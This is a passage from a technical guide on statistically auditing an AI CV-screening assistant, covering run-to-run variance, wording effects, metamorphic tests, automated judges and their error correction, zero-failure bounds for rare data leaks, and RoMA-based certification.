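The auditor has collected ten times as many recommendations, but the standard error has fallen only from 0.31 to 0.23 points. Unlimited runs would not bring it below 0.22. Testing 2,000 applications once each would bring it to 0.22, and testing 10,000 once each would bring it to 0.10. More runs reveal more about the same 1,000 people, but the next employer will receive applications from other people, whose CVs may cause problems that these don't.

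An auditor who treats the 10,000 recommendations from 1,000 people as independent results would report a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.23. To avoid this mistake, an auditor who uses bootstrapping should draw whole applications at random, keeping all the runs of each one together.

The right margin also depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the auditor only wants to know how the assistant treats these 1,000 people, perhaps because they have complained, the variance between applicants no longer adds to the standard error. Ten runs instead of one then reduce that error from 0.22 points to 0.07. A claim about future applicants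 needs the larger standard error that includes the variance between applicants.

### How many runs are worth paying for

Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of variance by having 16 models solve 99 programming problems, five times each under two prompts. On average, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five about 80% of the time. Unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the median model's margin of error by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. With correctly calculated margins, the test could not separate the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures, where answers vary more.

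Cost can change the conclusion. A new application is expensive if recruiters first have to establish that the applicant is qualified. Zhou and colleagues derive the most economical number of runs:

R = √(W / B × cost of an item / cost of a run)

Suppose recruiters charge €10 to assess a CV, a run of the assistant costs €0.10, and B and W are equal. The best number of runs per application is then √100 = 10. For €11,000, the auditor could test 1,000 applications ten times each, with a standard error of 0.23 points, or 1,089 applications once each, with a standard error of 0.30 points. The rule that it is better to add applications than runs therefore applies only when the auditor can get applications cheaply.

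The auditor can estimate B and W with a small pilot of two or three runs. With two runs, the estimate of W is half the share of applications whose two recommendations differ. It makes sense to spread the runs over different hours and days, because the load on the supplier's servers affects the output. It also makes sense to check that the software isn't returning saved answers.

The auditor should also fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. In the example with equal variances, a provider that ran the same 1,000 applications five times and reported only the best run would show a rate of about 0.74% on average, although the true rate is 1%. The reported rate would also tend to be too low if the provider tried several versions of its instructions on the test files and reported only the best result. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International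 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, calls for separate data for adjusting prompts and for reporting results. It describes failing to separate them as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

### Errors that more applications cannot reduce

Wording can introduce an error that all the test items share. Suppose the auditor copies all 1,000 applications into one template, and the true rejection rate varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error is then √(0.31² + 0.5²) = 0.59 points. Testing 100,000 applications in the same template would reduce it only to 0.50, because all of them share the template's error. Dividing the original 1,000 applications among five templates would reduce it to about 0.38.

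*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a general account of the error from wording, which shrinks as a test uses more wordings but not as it adds items. Margins of error that ignore it therefore become more misleading as items are added.

Messing compared three ways of spending a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. One plan ran each question three times with the same wording, and another ran as many different questions as possible once each. The third used results from a small pilot to choose between adding questions, wordings or runs. This pilot-based plan added questions until it had used all 200 in the pool, then added wordings. At larger budgets, its error was about half that of the plan that only added questions. At every budget, the plan with three identical runs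 had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-based plan.

The four wordings in that experiment gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, so wording had little effect. In an earlier study that Messing cites, formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points. Because the effect varies so much between studies, the auditor can't assume how large it will be for the screening assistant and has to include several wordings in the pilot.

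The wordings in the test should reflect those the system receives in use. Real applicants write their CVs in many ways, so the simplest method is to use their original files. The auditor can add variety by having a language model paraphrase some of them. People should check a sample of the paraphrases, because changing "led a team" to "helped to lead a team" changes the applicant's qualifications. The auditor should also vary the employer's job description in the same way, since every applicant for that job shares its wording.

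### Testing relations between outputs

Recruiters' time limits the number of qualified applicants in the test. Metamorphic testing avoids this limit because it doesn't require knowing whether any output is correct. The tester changes an input according to a rule, runs the system on both versions and checks whether the outputs are related as expected. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the method with language models, including many that test for bias and robustness.

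The table gives some relations for the screening assistant.

| Change to the application | Relation that should hold |
|---|---|
| Save the PDF as a Word file | The recommendation stays the same |
| Rename "Work experience" to "Employment history" | The recommendation stays the same |
| Change the applicant's first name | The recommendation stays the same |
| Add a licence that the job requires | A pass doesn't become a rejection |
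| Remove a qualification that the job requires | A rejection doesn't become a pass |

If the assistant passes an applicant's PDF but rejects the same CV as a Word file, at least one recommendation is wrong. The auditor doesn't need to know which one, so they can run these checks on thousands of applications that no recruiter has assessed.

When a system's answers vary from run to run, a single violation of an expected relation between them proves little. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a test of an AI agent may pass once and fail the next time even though the system has not changed. The auditor therefore needs a baseline from running identical files twice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants get different recommendations for two identical PDFs. If 12 get different recommendations for a PDF and a Word file with the same content, run-to-run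 variation can explain it, but if 40 do, the file format is affecting the result.

Testers need to choose the relations carefully. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that classifies film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. They replace "good" with "excellent", which should leave the label unchanged. But in a CV, changing "good French" to "excellent French" could rightly change the recommendation. Like other robustness tests, metamorphic testing can't replace measuring the error rate.

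### Reporting consistency as well as the average

Two systems with the same error rate can treat people very differently. The table shows three imaginary versions of the assistant, each tested on 1,000 qualified applicants. Each version wrongly rejects an average of ten people per run, or 1%.

| Version | Who is at risk | Rejected at least once in ten runs | Standard error with ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
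| Fixed | 10 people, who fail every time | 1% | 0.31 points |
| Borderline | 20 people, each with a 50% chance of failing | 2% | 0.23 points |
| Lottery | All 1,000, each with a 1% chance of failing | 9.6% | 0.10 points |

The fixed version always gives the same answers, but it may be the most worrying of the three because the ten people could have something in common, such as a foreign degree. In the borderline version, the variance is split about evenly, as in the earlier calculation, and the result for 20 people depends on luck. The lottery version exposes everyone to the same risk, but nobody can explain its mistakes by looking at the applicant. The average doesn't show these differences, so the auditor should also report how many people got different recommendations in different runs and examine the files of those the assistant rejected every time.

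Researchers and standards bodies have begun to ask for such measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as separate dimensions of reliability, and argues that a more capable system isn't automatically more reliable. In a response to NIST on a draft guide to automated testing, scholars at Princeton asked for evaluations to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy, drawing on a study that applied twelve measures of reliability to 14 leading models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* had invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. Guidance published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft. It recommends several runs per item and suggests average scores for typical performance but worst-case figures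 for assessing risk.

In the other NIST publication, Keller and colleagues separate the two kinds of variance using generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each system. They fitted these to results from 22 language models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models scored about 83%. The first set asked about simple tables, and the language models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. The second set asked whether arguments were logically valid, and its questions were more alike but the answers to each one varied more. The method often gives narrower margins of error than simple averages do, but it requires more assumptions. An audit with only ten wrong rejections would give the auditor little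 data for checking them.

### Does forcing determinism make a system more compliant?

A provider could try to eliminate the variation instead of measuring it. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, and software whose calculations don't depend on batch size removes most of the rest. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source serving program, gained such a mode that year. Software of this kind runs more slowly. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a small model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally and 42 seconds with identical outputs guaranteed. The screening assistant's provider can set the temperature itself, but only its supplier can change how the servers handle batches.

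Khatchadourian and Franco consider identical outputs essential in finance, where an examiner may ask a bank to reproduce a decision years later. Reproducibility would also be useful in hiring, because engineers could replay a wrongful rejection to find the fault, and two people who submitted identical files would get the same recommendation. If a rule requires reproducibility, determinism makes the system more compliant.

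Making the system deterministic does not help with the 1% claim, though. If the provider does this to the borderline version in the table, about ten of the 20 people at risk will always fail and the other ten will always pass, so the error rate will still be about 1%. One of those 20 people who sends the same CV to ten employers with the same criteria would previously have passed about five times, but may now fail all ten. The outcome is also no less arbitrary, because a different heading in the CV might reverse it. Messing notes that a temperature of 0 hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

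Determinism also makes the assistant harder to test. Ten runs of the same file now all give the same answer, so the standard error goes back up from 0.23 to 0.31 points, and the auditor can no longer see which applicants were borderline. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness.

The provider could use the variation to avoid some wrong rejections. For high-stakes decisions, Khatchadourian and Franco also suggest running the model several times and acting only if the results agree. Suppose the borderline version scores every application five times and recommends rejection only if all five scores are too low. Each of the 20 people then has a 1 in 32 chance of rejection, and the rate of wrong rejections falls from 1% to about 0.06%. Recruiters would have to read more applications from unqualified people, and the provider would pay for five runs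 instead of one. The rule would not help the ten people whom the fixed version always rejects. But unlike determinism alone, it would reduce the number of qualified people who lose their chance at a job.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that the first question should be which differences between two runs affect later steps, not whether the outputs are identical. Two runs that explain a pass in different words are equivalent if the employer's software uses only the recommendation. The paper proposes letting the model vary freely between two fixed points, then checking its result against preset conditions before anything acts on it. For the screening assistant, one condition could be that a rejection must name a requirement the applicant doesn't meet, and a recruiter must confirm it. The provider would save the application, the settings,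 the output and the result of the check. It could then show an authority how the assistant came to reject a nurse in March, even if the same model would pass her today.

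## Grading the answers with human and automated judges

The assistant recommends either a rejection or a closer review, so a short script can count the results. Free text is harder to grade. Suppose the provider adopts the condition that every rejection name a requirement the applicant doesn't meet, and the assistant writes reasons such as "no valid nursing licence". The auditor could test a second claim, that *at most 1% of these reasons are faulty*. A reason is faulty if it cites a requirement that the employer never set or that the applicant meets. The assistant can word the same reason in hundreds of ways, so someone has to compare each reason with the CV and the job description.

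If a recruiter needs three minutes per reason, 10,000 reasons take 500 hours. Large audits therefore use an automated judge, an AI model that decides whether another system's output breaks a rule. The auditor gives it the rule, the output and any documents it needs, and it returns a verdict, usually with a justification. Because the auditor counts these verdicts, missed violations make the assistant look more compliant than it is, and false alarms make it look less compliant.

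### Constant verdicts, changing reasons

A simple check on a judge is to ask it the same question many times. Shergadwala (2026) did this in *The Stability Trap* for two human resources tasks: turning notes about an employee into a performance review, and turning an employee's work history into a "career vision statement". Four models each wrote a text for 80 invented employees. Each model then judged all 320 texts 90 times, for a total of 115,200 judgments. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether a text followed its instructions. Some questions were objective, such as whether a review had at most 200 words, and others were subjective, such as whether its tone was constructive. The temperature was 0 throughout.

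Verdict stability was the share of runs that gave the same answer. To measure reasoning stability, software extracted the core of each justification (a number, a quotation or an assertion), grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the share of runs in the largest group. Average verdict stability was above 99% for both tasks and both kinds of question, but reasoning stability varied widely.

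| Question for the judge | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the vision statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid absolute terms such as "always"? | 47% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the review give at least two project examples? | 96% |

A judge could confirm in every run that a review met the word limit, yet count its words as 185 in one run and 192 in another. At least one of those counts is wrong, so the audit file contains false evidence even if the verdict is right. The result for the action-oriented statement is less worrying than Shergadwala suggests, because a judge that cites the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next may have found good evidence both times.

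Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code to check whatever it can, such as word counts and exact phrases, and reserving the judge for questions of meaning. The screening assistant's provider could make this easier by having the model choose its reason from the employer's list of conditions. A script could then confirm that the reason is on the list, and the judge would only have to decide whether the applicant meets that condition.

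The experiment measured stability, not accuracy. A judge that answered "yes" to everything would have perfectly stable verdicts.

### How often judges agree with people

The auditor has to compare a judge's verdicts with people's to measure its accuracy. Judges tend to do well on narrow questions when they are given the evidence. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), people checked 272 verdicts from tests of a neuroimaging assistant and confirmed 96% of them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with the majority view of three people on 200 records of coding agents at work. The judges agreed well with the people on simple checks, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

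Code can sometimes replace the judge even on questions of meaning. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a flight-booking agent against 20 rules. Code checked 16 of them, and a language model helped to check the other four, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. After comparing their checks with human labels, the researchers scored all their methods again with code alone. The best tests caught the agent breaking 60% of the rules with the language model's help and 55% with code alone.

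Some automated judges are too lenient. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge gave a university's policy chatbot an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave it 1.24. Their agreement was only 0.14 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In an audit, leniency is a worse fault than strictness. Marino and Lane point out that if an automated assessment wrongly finds a system compliant, nobody makes the necessary repairs.

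Automated judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), three versions of a judge's instructions led to the same label for 75% of responses, but the final labels matched a human rater's on only 72 of 105. In 22 of the 33 disagreements, the rater thought the model had given safe help, and in 15 of those the judge decided that the model had simply complied with the request.

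Judges built by different companies can share such errors. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three senior law students and three recent models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, to grade legal analyses of 22 freedom of expression cases. The models agreed with one another more than the students agreed among themselves, but the models agreed only weakly with the students.

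### Judging documents against the AI Act

An auditor may also want a judge to read the provider's documentation. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can do this for the AI Act. Companies rarely publish such documents, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to generate fictional ones in three steps. The model first described AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including hiring. It then wrote profiles specifying whether and how each system would break one of five articles, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Finally, it wrote an excerpt of technical documentation to fit each profile. This produced 120 excerpts, a third of them intended to show compliance.

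Six people with legal training, from a law student to qualified attorneys, labelled the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten models scored the excerpts on the same scale, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the median of the three human scores.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the lawyers' median score, with a kappa of 0.863, weighted to penalise large differences more heavily. It matched the median exactly on 60% of the excerpts and was within one point on 113 of the 120. The weakest model, o3 mini, had a kappa of 0.624 and scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the lawyers did and 2% lower. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient on average but reduced its kappa from 0.775 to 0.722.

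The lawyers agreed with one another only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. This measure also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Part of the disagreement arose because one lawyer was consistently strict and another consistently generous. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786.

The figures 0.863 and 0.651 are not directly comparable, because they are different statistics and the median of three scores is steadier than any one lawyer's. They therefore don't show that Gemini assesses compliance better than lawyers. A fairer comparison, on 60 excerpts, replaced one lawyer at a time with a model. In 91% of comparisons, Gemini's score was at least as close to the remaining lawyers' scores as the replaced lawyer's was. This result supports using such a model as an additional reader.

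However, judges can agree closely and still be wrong. One excerpt described a traffic monitor trained mainly on data from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas had about 35% of the roads but less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. GPT-4.1 mini had written the excerpt to depict a breach of the data rules, but the lawyers scored it 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini scored it 3. The strictest lawyer explained that the article has few clear-cut requirements, so the minimum was hard to identify.

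A judge that reads only documentation also can't tell whether the documentation is true. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write their documentation to get a favourable verdict.

### Correcting the count for the judge's mistakes

An auditor who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct the result. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it clears. The judge's flags consist of the violations it catches and its false alarms:

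observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common something is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges.

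Suppose the judge catches 90% of faulty reasons, clears 98% of acceptable ones and flags 300 of 10,000 reasons, or 3%. The estimated true rate of faulty reasons is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. About 102 of the 300 flags are correct and 198 are false alarms. Acceptable reasons are so much more common than faulty ones that even a small error rate on them produces most of the flags.

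The estimate therefore depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Result against the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0% | Pass |
| 98% | 1.1% | Fail |
| 99% | 2.2% | Fail |

A one-percentage-point error in measuring the judge's specificity is enough to reverse the result. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

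To measure both rates, people have to label some of the outputs. Suppose recruiters label 1,000 randomly chosen reasons. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 2.2%. If the auditor used only the recruiters' labels, the margin would be about 0.7 points. The judge would need a specificity of roughly 99.4% before the corrected estimate was more precise than the labels alone. On real data from chatbot comparisons, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried gave a more precise result than human labels would have.

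Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares one version of it with the simple correction. The auditor starts with the rate people found and adjusts it if the judge's results suggest the labelled sample was unusual. Suppose recruiters find 12 faulty reasons in their 1,000, or 1.2%, while the judge flags 3.4% of that sample but only 3.0% of all the reasons. The sample probably contained slightly too many faulty reasons. With a judge this accurate, the best adjustment is about 0.3 times the difference, so the estimate becomes 1.2 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.08%. The margin of error falls from 0.7 to about 0.6 percentage points, a modest gain for 10,000 automated verdicts.

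An auditor who needs a decision can adjust the pass mark instead of the estimate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, first calculate what share of outputs the judge would flag if the system were exactly at the limit. In the example, where the limit is 1%, the judge would flag 2.88%. They then set the pass mark far enough below that share that a system at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. With 1,000 labelled reasons, the pass mark is about 2.1%. Since the judge would flag 2.0% even if every reason were acceptable, only an almost flawless assistant could expect to pass. If the auditor knew the judge's error rates exactly, the pass mark would be about 2.6%, and an assistant with a true rate of up to 0.5% would usually pass.

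All these calculations assume that the judge makes mistakes equally often on the labelled sample and on the rest, which may not be true if the sample comes from another system. Fiedler measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to the confident conclusion that the worse one was better. If the screening assistant's provider switches to a different language model, the auditor needs new labels.

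### Checking the judge during an audit

In this example, the best remedy for false alarms is to have recruiters review every reason the judge flags. At three minutes each, 300 reasons take 15 hours. If the recruiters confirm 102 of them, the estimated rate is 102 / 10,000 / 0.90, again about 1.1%. This estimate no longer depends on the judge's specificity, so a small error in measuring the specificity can't shift it between 0% and 2.2%. The sampling margin is now only about 0.2 points, but the result is still too close to the limit for a firm conclusion.

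The auditor still needs to know how many violations the judge misses. About 11 faulty reasons remain among the 9,700 that it cleared, so a random sample of 1,000 cleared reasons would contain only about one. A more efficient method is to have recruiters write a few hundred faulty reasons, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the judge catches. Invented faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the measured sensitivity is probably a little too high. Reviewing some cleared reasons is still worthwhile because it can reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to invent.

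The labelled sample has to be large enough for the decision. In *EADC* (2026), a benchmark for compliance tasks, a judge's average score was very close to a legal expert's on 36 responses, but that sample is too small to show whether a judge's specificity is 97% or 98%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a judge that correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs of review comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers rightly corrected their results for these errors and included the uncertainty in their margins. But the specificity in that test was uncertain by almost four percentage points either way, which is far too much for a 1% limit.

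The auditor should fix the judge's version, instructions and settings before the test, and measure its error rates again if any of them changes. Adding judges from other companies can help if the recruiters review every reason that at least one judge flags. Together, the judges will catch more violations to the extent that they miss different ones, and the extra false alarms will only add to the recruiters' reviewing time.

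The audit report should give the number of labelled outputs, the judge's error rates with their margins, and the result before and after correction. It should also say how often the judges disagreed with one another and with people, and how often people disagreed among themselves. It should include raw counts with any kappa, because when almost every output passes, kappa can be low even if the judges nearly always agree. On one of Shergadwala's questions, the judges' answers agreed 99.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.52.

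### When experts disagree about the rule

The correction formula assumes that every reason is either faulty or not. Lee and colleagues say they treat human judgment as the truth and assume that people have already resolved any disagreement. But sometimes experts disagree because the rule is unclear. In *AIReg-Bench*, the widest split concerned the risk management of a credit-scoring system, which one lawyer scored 1 and the other two scored 5. The median is 5, so an automated judge that rated compliance very likely would count as perfectly accurate, even though one of the three lawyers thought it very unlikely.

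Suppose an employer asks for "good communication skills", and the assistant rejects someone because "the CV shows little teamwork". One recruiter accepts the reason because they consider teamwork part of communication. Another considers it faulty because the employer never mentioned teamwork. Asking ten more recruiters would show which reading is more popular, but not which is correct.

The auditor first has to separate such cases from ordinary mistakes. The recruiters should label the reasons independently, explain each label in writing, and then discuss any disagreements. If one of them overlooked a line in the CV, they will soon agree. Where they still differ, the auditor can write out both readings and have the recruiters label the disputed reasons under each. If 60 reasons are faulty under the lenient reading and 102 under the strict one, the estimated rates are 0.7% and 1.1%, assuming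 the judge catches 90% of the violations in both cases. With a limit of 1%, the assistant passes under the lenient reading and fails under the strict one, so the auditor should report both results. If both rates were below 1%, the disagreement would not affect the conclusion.

The employer can clarify what it meant by communication skills, but a standard, an authority or a court has to settle the meaning of an unclear term in the AI Act. Until one does, the provider can protect itself by meeting the stricter reading.

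An automated judge can hide disagreement over the intended reading, because it may apply the same reading every time. Shergadwala's judges gave their most stable verdicts on the subjective questions, where people would be most likely to disagree. The auditor should therefore put the intended reading into the judge's instructions and, if the dispute is unresolved, run the judge once with each reading.

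## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Wrong rejections and faulty reasons are common enough for an auditor to count. Other failures are serious enough to matter even at rates so low that an ordinary test will probably contain none. Suppose the assistant occasionally reveals another applicant's data, for example by citing a stranger's sick leave as the reason for a rejection. The provider claims that *this happens in at most 1 of 10,000 applications*. The auditor runs 1,000 applications and finds no leak. The usual standard error can't measure the uncertainty in this result, because it is zero whenever a test finds no failures, even though the assistant may still leak.

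### The zero-failure bound

Instead, the auditor can ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became implausible. The failure rate, p, is the probability that an input drawn from the stated conditions of use leads to a prohibited output. One test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

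(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is almost exactly e^(−np). Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3.0, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have contained at least one failure. This bound is known as the "rule of three", and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to papers from 1934 and 1983. The table shows how many tests the rule requires and what they cost at €0.10 per run, the price assumed earlier for the assistant.

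| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests required | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | €30 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | €300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | €3,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | €300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | €300 million |

The auditor's 1,000 clean tests exclude only leak rates above 0.3%, which is 30 times the limit. An assistant that leaked in 1 of 1,000 cases would have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The auditor needs about 30,000 clean tests to support the claim. Running that many is practical because nobody has to judge whether the applicants are qualified. The auditor can put invented details, such as a unique phone number, in every test file and have a script search each output for details from other files. If the script catches only 90% of leaks, perhaps because the model paraphrases some of them, the auditor needs about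 33,300 clean tests.

To have a good chance of passing, the provider needs a product that leaks far less often than the limit allows. An assistant that leaks in exactly 1 of 10,000 cases has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. The chance rises to 22% if it leaks in 1 of 20,000 cases, and to 74% if it leaks in 1 of 100,000.

Published safety tests are usually too small to establish such low limits on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight collections of test prompts. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough for a limit of 1%, but the largest has 2,100, too few for a limit of 0.1%. A model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT.

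An audit can allow for one leak if it runs more tests. With one leak the bound is about 4.7/n, so the auditor needs roughly 47,400 tests instead of 30,000. The auditor must choose between these plans in advance. If the auditor starts with 30,000 tests and adds 17,400 only after seeing a leak, an assistant exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Some bounds, such as the one used in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026), stay valid whenever the auditor decides to stop, but they require somewhat more tests.

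### Ruling out failures without testing

Ray and Thakkar also show how to reduce the number of tests needed when part of a program provably cannot fail. Suppose engineers can prove from the assistant's code that it has access to only one applicant's file, except when two applicants have the same name. If this happens in 1% of applications, no leak can occur in the other 99%. The assistant may then leak in up to 1% of the namesake cases and still meet the overall limit of 1 in 10,000. About 300 leak-free tests on namesakes are enough, instead of 30,000 on all applications.

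By the same reasoning, testing against a failure rate limit of one in a billion takes 3 million tests instead of 3 billion if engineers can rule out failures in all but a thousandth of cases. Ray and Thakkar's tool handles ordinary deterministic programs, so an auditor could use the idea for the code that decides which files the model sees, but not for the model itself.

Testing safeguards separately is a more doubtful way to save tests. Suppose two filters screen every reason, and another applicant's data get out only if both filters miss them. The auditor plants such data in 300 test reasons for each filter, and the filters catch everything. This supports a limit of 1% on each filter's miss rate, and multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 10,000 after 600 tests. Multiplying assumes that the filters fail independently, but if both recognise names from the same list, they will miss the same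 unusual names. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a bound from 2020 that doesn't assume independence and depends on the total number of clean tests. With 600 tests, it supports a much weaker limit of 0.5%.

### A public limit and a certificate

The provider itself chose the limit of 1 in 10,000. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification scheme in which a public authority sets the limit. In the first stage, the authority publishes an acceptable failure probability and an operating domain, the range of inputs and conditions to which the limit applies. In the second stage, the developer uses two sampling methods, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

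Levy and Perl's model is aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. They point out that no major jurisdiction has yet set such limits for high-risk AI, and they want public deliberation about what the limits should be.

The second stage is meant to avoid the huge numbers in the table by using more information from each test. A simple count records only whether the system failed. RoMA also records how close it came. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the method for networks that sort inputs into categories, such as image classifiers. It has four steps:

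1. The tester takes an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a truck, and makes about 1,000 copies with small random changes.
2. The network gives each copy a confidence score for every possible label, and the tester records the highest score of any wrong label.
3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, the tester rescales them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and checks again. If they still don't fit, RoMA returns no result.
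4. The tester calculates what share of the curve lies above a chosen confidence level, such as 60%. This share is the estimated probability that a random change will cause a confident mistake.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. A score of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, and about 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation gives an estimate even if none of the 1,000 copies scored near 0.6.

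gRoMA extends this from one input to a whole category. The tester runs RoMA on a sample of inputs from the category, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general statistical bound, to calculate how far the average could be from the true value. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, tried this on an image classifier with 100 images from each of ten categories. The share of small changes that the network withstood ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

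They allowed an error of five percentage points, so the result for cats guarantees a failure rate below about 5.5%, not below 0.5%. Even this guarantee depends on the assumption that robustness varies little between images. If an image's robustness could be anything from 0% to 100%, Hoeffding's inequality would give no useful guarantee for an error this small with only 100 images.

### The normality assumption

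RoMA can estimate rare failures only because it assumes that the far end of the curve has the same shape as the middle. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of 10,000 images produced normally distributed scores without rescaling. With rescaling, the method returned a result for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. If the images without a result are unusually fragile, leaving them out of the average makes the network look more robust than it is.

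Passing the normality test doesn't establish the shape of the distribution's tail either. Suppose 1 in 100,000 changed copies triggers a separate fault in the network. A sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a copy, and the other copies' scores may not reveal the fault. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system could be certified.

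When the scores don't fit, the paper suggests narrowing the operating domain or checking every input in a small domain. Its example for language models is to replace typing errors with substitutions of similar words, for which the scores usually fit. But applicants will still make typing errors in their CVs, so a certificate that excludes those errors because of a statistical difficulty covers less than the employer needs.

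RoMA also requires confidence scores, so black-box access as defined earlier isn't enough. And the tester can't apply it directly to the leak claim, because the assistant gives its reasons in free text, not as labels from a fixed list, so there is no runner-up label whose score the tester could record.

### How well the scheme has been validated

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) checked RoMA's accuracy by comparing it with Exact Count, a program that calculates the true share of failures in very small networks. Their results differed by at most one percentage point. On some of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while Exact Count didn't finish within 24 hours, so there was no exact figure to compare RoMA's answers with.

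Levy and Perl also tested RoMA on random typing errors, where the scores did not fit the normal distribution. RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. Both estimates were within 0.2 percentage points, but the second overstated robustness, which is the less safe direction for an error.

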